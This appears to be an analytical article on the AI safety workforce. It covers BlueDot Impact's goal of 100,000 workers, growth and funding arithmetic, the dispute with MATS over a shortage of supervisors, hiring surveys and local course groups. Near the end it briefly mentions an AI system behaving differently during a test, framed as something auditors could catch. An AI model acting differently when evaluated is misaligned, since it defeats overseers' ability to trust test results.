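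Erwan mentors in this track too. In MATS's *BlueDot Impact (Dewi Erwan)*, he suggests that fellows might persuade members of elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads or product managers at fast-growing startups to devote themselves to AI safety. He also suggests workshops to teach policymakers about the risks of AI and what governments could do. The workshops are general education, since policymakers are supposed to return to their jobs afterward, whereas BlueDot wants people in the other groups to leave their occupations.

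### From 2,000 workers to 100,000

BlueDot justifies this search with its target of 100,000 full-time AI safety workers by 2030, up from about 2,000. In the startup studio post, it called this growth necessary "to prevent worst-case scenarios" but did not explain how it arrived at either figure. In *Work with us*, published after the $25 million grant, BlueDot asked for only "thousands more people".

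Fiftyfold growth from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030 requires growing 119% a year, or doubling about every ten and a half months. If "by 2030" means by the start of that year, the rate is 166%. Staff at AI safety organisations grew from an estimated 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. The table applies both rates to BlueDot's 2,000.

| End of year | Workers needed to reach 100,000 | Workers at 40% a year |
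|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 4,400 | 2,800 |
| 2027 | 9,600 | 3,900 |
| 2028 | 20,900 | 5,500 |
| 2029 | 45,700 | 7,700 |
| 2030 | 100,000 | 10,800 |

The field is already behind, since it needed about 4,000 workers by October 2026 and Erwan put the number then at two to three thousand. The starting point is uncertain because BlueDot's count of 2,000 is nearly twice the other count for the same year, 1,100. The lower count covers organisations that work on AI safety, so BlueDot may have also counted people at universities, companies or government departments that mainly do other things. Starting from 1,100, the field would have to grow by 146% a year.

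BlueDot's courses could supply only a small part of the increase. If a quarter of graduates found jobs in the field, the share BlueDot claims, it would need 392,000 graduates to fill the 98,000 new positions. That is 39 times as many people as it has trained since 2022.

Supervision would be harder still. Suppose it takes three years in the field to learn to supervise others, and nobody leaves. On the path to 100,000, only the 9,600 people in the field by the end of 2027 could supervise at the end of 2030, so each would have nine or ten newcomers. At 40% growth, each would have fewer than two. Recruiting people who have already managed teams elsewhere is the obvious solution, and is perhaps the best argument for BlueDot's wider audience, though it doesn't apply to people who are beginners in their profession.

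Paying 100,000 people $150,000 each would cost $15 billion a year. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety expected to give a little under $2 billion in 2026, by a rough public tally that counts some money twice. Even if they spent all of it on salaries, it would employ only about 12,000 people. Companies and governments would therefore have to pay most of the workforce, probably by assigning the work to security engineers, public health officials and inspectors they already employ.

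BlueDot's plan for defence in depth includes such occupations in the workforce, but BlueDot has not said whether people must join an AI safety organisation to count towards its target of 100,000. If they must, the target is out of reach. It is much less far-fetched if it includes, for example, a cybersecurity specialist who starts protecting AI models at the company where she already works, and a course that helps her do so is then both recruitment and general education.

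### The dispute over the bottleneck

In *The Bridge*, a description of planned career grants, BlueDot Impact wrote that the field's biggest bottleneck is getting the right people to commit fully, not "ideas or funding". It has also called the gap between the speed of AI progress and the growth of the safety workforce "the most dangerous mismatch of our time".

MATS found a different shortage when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported that many talented juniors were arriving, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. These organisations hired only people who could work alone from the start, and trusted a reference from a colleague they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

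An organisation with two senior researchers who can each supervise three people has six junior places. If 100 good juniors apply, 94 are rejected. A successful course that doubles the number of applicants raises that to 194. One more senior researcher would add three places. If supervision is the bottleneck, a course that attracts more beginners mostly produces more rejections, though the organisation might get six slightly better juniors.

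*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals and seven people who lead organisations or help them hire. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Some employers spend five minutes on an application, and at that rate reading them all would take 56 hours. The 669 unsuccessful applicants together spent far longer writing theirs. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Yet positions stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person.

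A field can have hundreds of applicants and still lack the few it wants. BlueDot reached much the same conclusion when it asked hiring managers at more than ten AI safety organisations what they needed. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers found it hard to find people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work on their own. One of BlueDot's composite profiles of such people is a policy lead who has worked directly with government, knows people there, and can turn technical research into short memos. Most of the organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries at large technology companies.

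BlueDot and MATS agree that the field is short of experienced people but differ over what to do about it. MATS wants training programmes to develop researchers who can eventually mentor others, and to give employers a standard evaluation of each participant by a mentor the employers trust. BlueDot thinks the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and recommends its own AGI Strategy course to provide it. BlueDot may be right, but it has an interest in promoting its course, and its post doesn't include the questions it asked managers or how many gave each reply.

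A survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations provides better evidence for BlueDot. When they suggested ways to prepare for a job, they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, ahead of fellowships such as Talos and MATS, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that several leaders said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough background for a talented applicant, or for one with one to three years of relevant experience. They made an exception for technical AI research, the work the organisers designed the original course for.

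The experienced professionals in the interviews had less success. They averaged 15 years of experience, and many had spent hundreds of hours on courses, fellowships, conferences and applications. Some employers had trouble judging their qualifications, or tested whether they knew the community's events and vocabulary. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard several times that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for the field. People like these already have the context that BlueDot's course provides, but they lack someone who can vouch for them. A course can provide such a person only if a facilitator or fellow participant knows the employer.

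These professionals may not be typical. Most came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so people who found a job quickly are probably missing. Employers also had reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Neither side has published how often experienced outsiders succeed once hired, which matters most here.

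### Courses run locally

Organisers of local AI safety groups complain instead that people who want to start a course in their own city are often told to just send everyone to BlueDot. The organisers admire BlueDot but think one central course can't replace many small ones.

Part of the case for local groups is that BlueDot turns many applicants away. In March 2025, it accepted 28% of applicants to its alignment course, 27% for the economics course, 47% for governance, and 60 to 70% for the five-day introduction. A Hungarian group that offered its own online course heard from many grateful participants who had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected. BlueDot could accept more people, but local groups have other advantages. A friend in a local group may be more persuasive than a website, and an organiser in Brussels knows which offices are hiring there.

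Local groups also train the people who run them. Someone who organises a reading group has to recruit, manage and raise money, skills that BlueDot now looks for in founders. ML4Good began as part of a student group in Paris, and BlueDot grew out of one in Cambridge. BlueDot might not exist if everyone in 2021 had sent newcomers to an existing course.

Critics answer that AI safety, apart from governance, is not a local problem, and that newcomers do best on the strongest course they can find. A central course can choose from applicants worldwide and probably costs less per participant than a group with paid staff. An organiser who has run a group and taught for BlueDot expected the best local groups to be at leading universities or in cities such as San Francisco, London, Washington and Brussels. Nobody seems to have compared the costs and results carefully.

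Erwan agreed with much of the organisers' argument. He said it was a mistake to avoid a project because someone else was already doing it, and that he would like BlueDot to have a serious rival. The organisers also found that BlueDot was most interested in experienced professionals from outside the AI safety community. If so, students and recent graduates may depend more on local groups as BlueDot moves towards senior people.

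### What employers need in 2026

AI is changing which recruits are useful. AI agents now do some of the work that alignment teams used to give to junior staff, such as writing experiment code. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers got far more out of these tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more who could choose good research questions, judge what AI systems produce, and work with governments.

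These are predictions, and a reader asked MATS how well those in its 2024 report had held up. The author replied that he had not checked systematically. He thought the broad types of job were still right, but that demand was moving from people who carry out experiments towards people who set the direction.

If he is right, a course for young engineers loses some of its value as recruitment. BlueDot still serves them. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which runs to June, lists 28 posts from 2026, and 13 of them look like reports on technical research projects. In another, BlueDot encourages participants in its research sprint to "vibe-code" their projects, letting an AI system write the code. This is sensible advice for someone with a few weeks to spare, but it makes the finished project weaker evidence of what the participant can do. Employers may then rely even more on personal references,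 which newcomers don't have.

Organisations that stop hiring juniors will have fewer seniors a few years later. Each organisation can save time by hiring only people who need no supervision, but the field then has to find its experienced people elsewhere. Recruiting from other professions would help, especially in policy, operations and management. It would help less in technical safety research, where the MATS interviewees thought the most important skill was knowing which questions are worth pursuing.

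GovAI announced in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it will adapt its talent programmes to support careers other than research and policy, the two it is known for, but it didn't specify which. It also planned a larger presence in Washington. This fits what MATS heard about governance, that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and can learn much of it only by working in government.

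New audit laws for AI companies in California and Illinois should create demand for more ordinary work. For an audit, people inside the company have to keep records and test systems, and people outside it have to check the results. Accountants, lawyers and safety inspectors already know much of this work, but few of them know how a language model can fail. They need to learn about AI but don't need to change professions.

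BlueDot's courses leave out compliance, although its 2025 plan listed auditors among the workers the field needs. BlueDot may reasonably doubt that compliance paperwork will prevent a catastrophe, and commercial trainers will probably teach compliance anyway. But an auditor who has studied how an AI system might behave differently during a test is more likely to notice when a company's evidence is weak. Her employer would also pay her salary, so she could join BlueDot's 100,000 without a grant.
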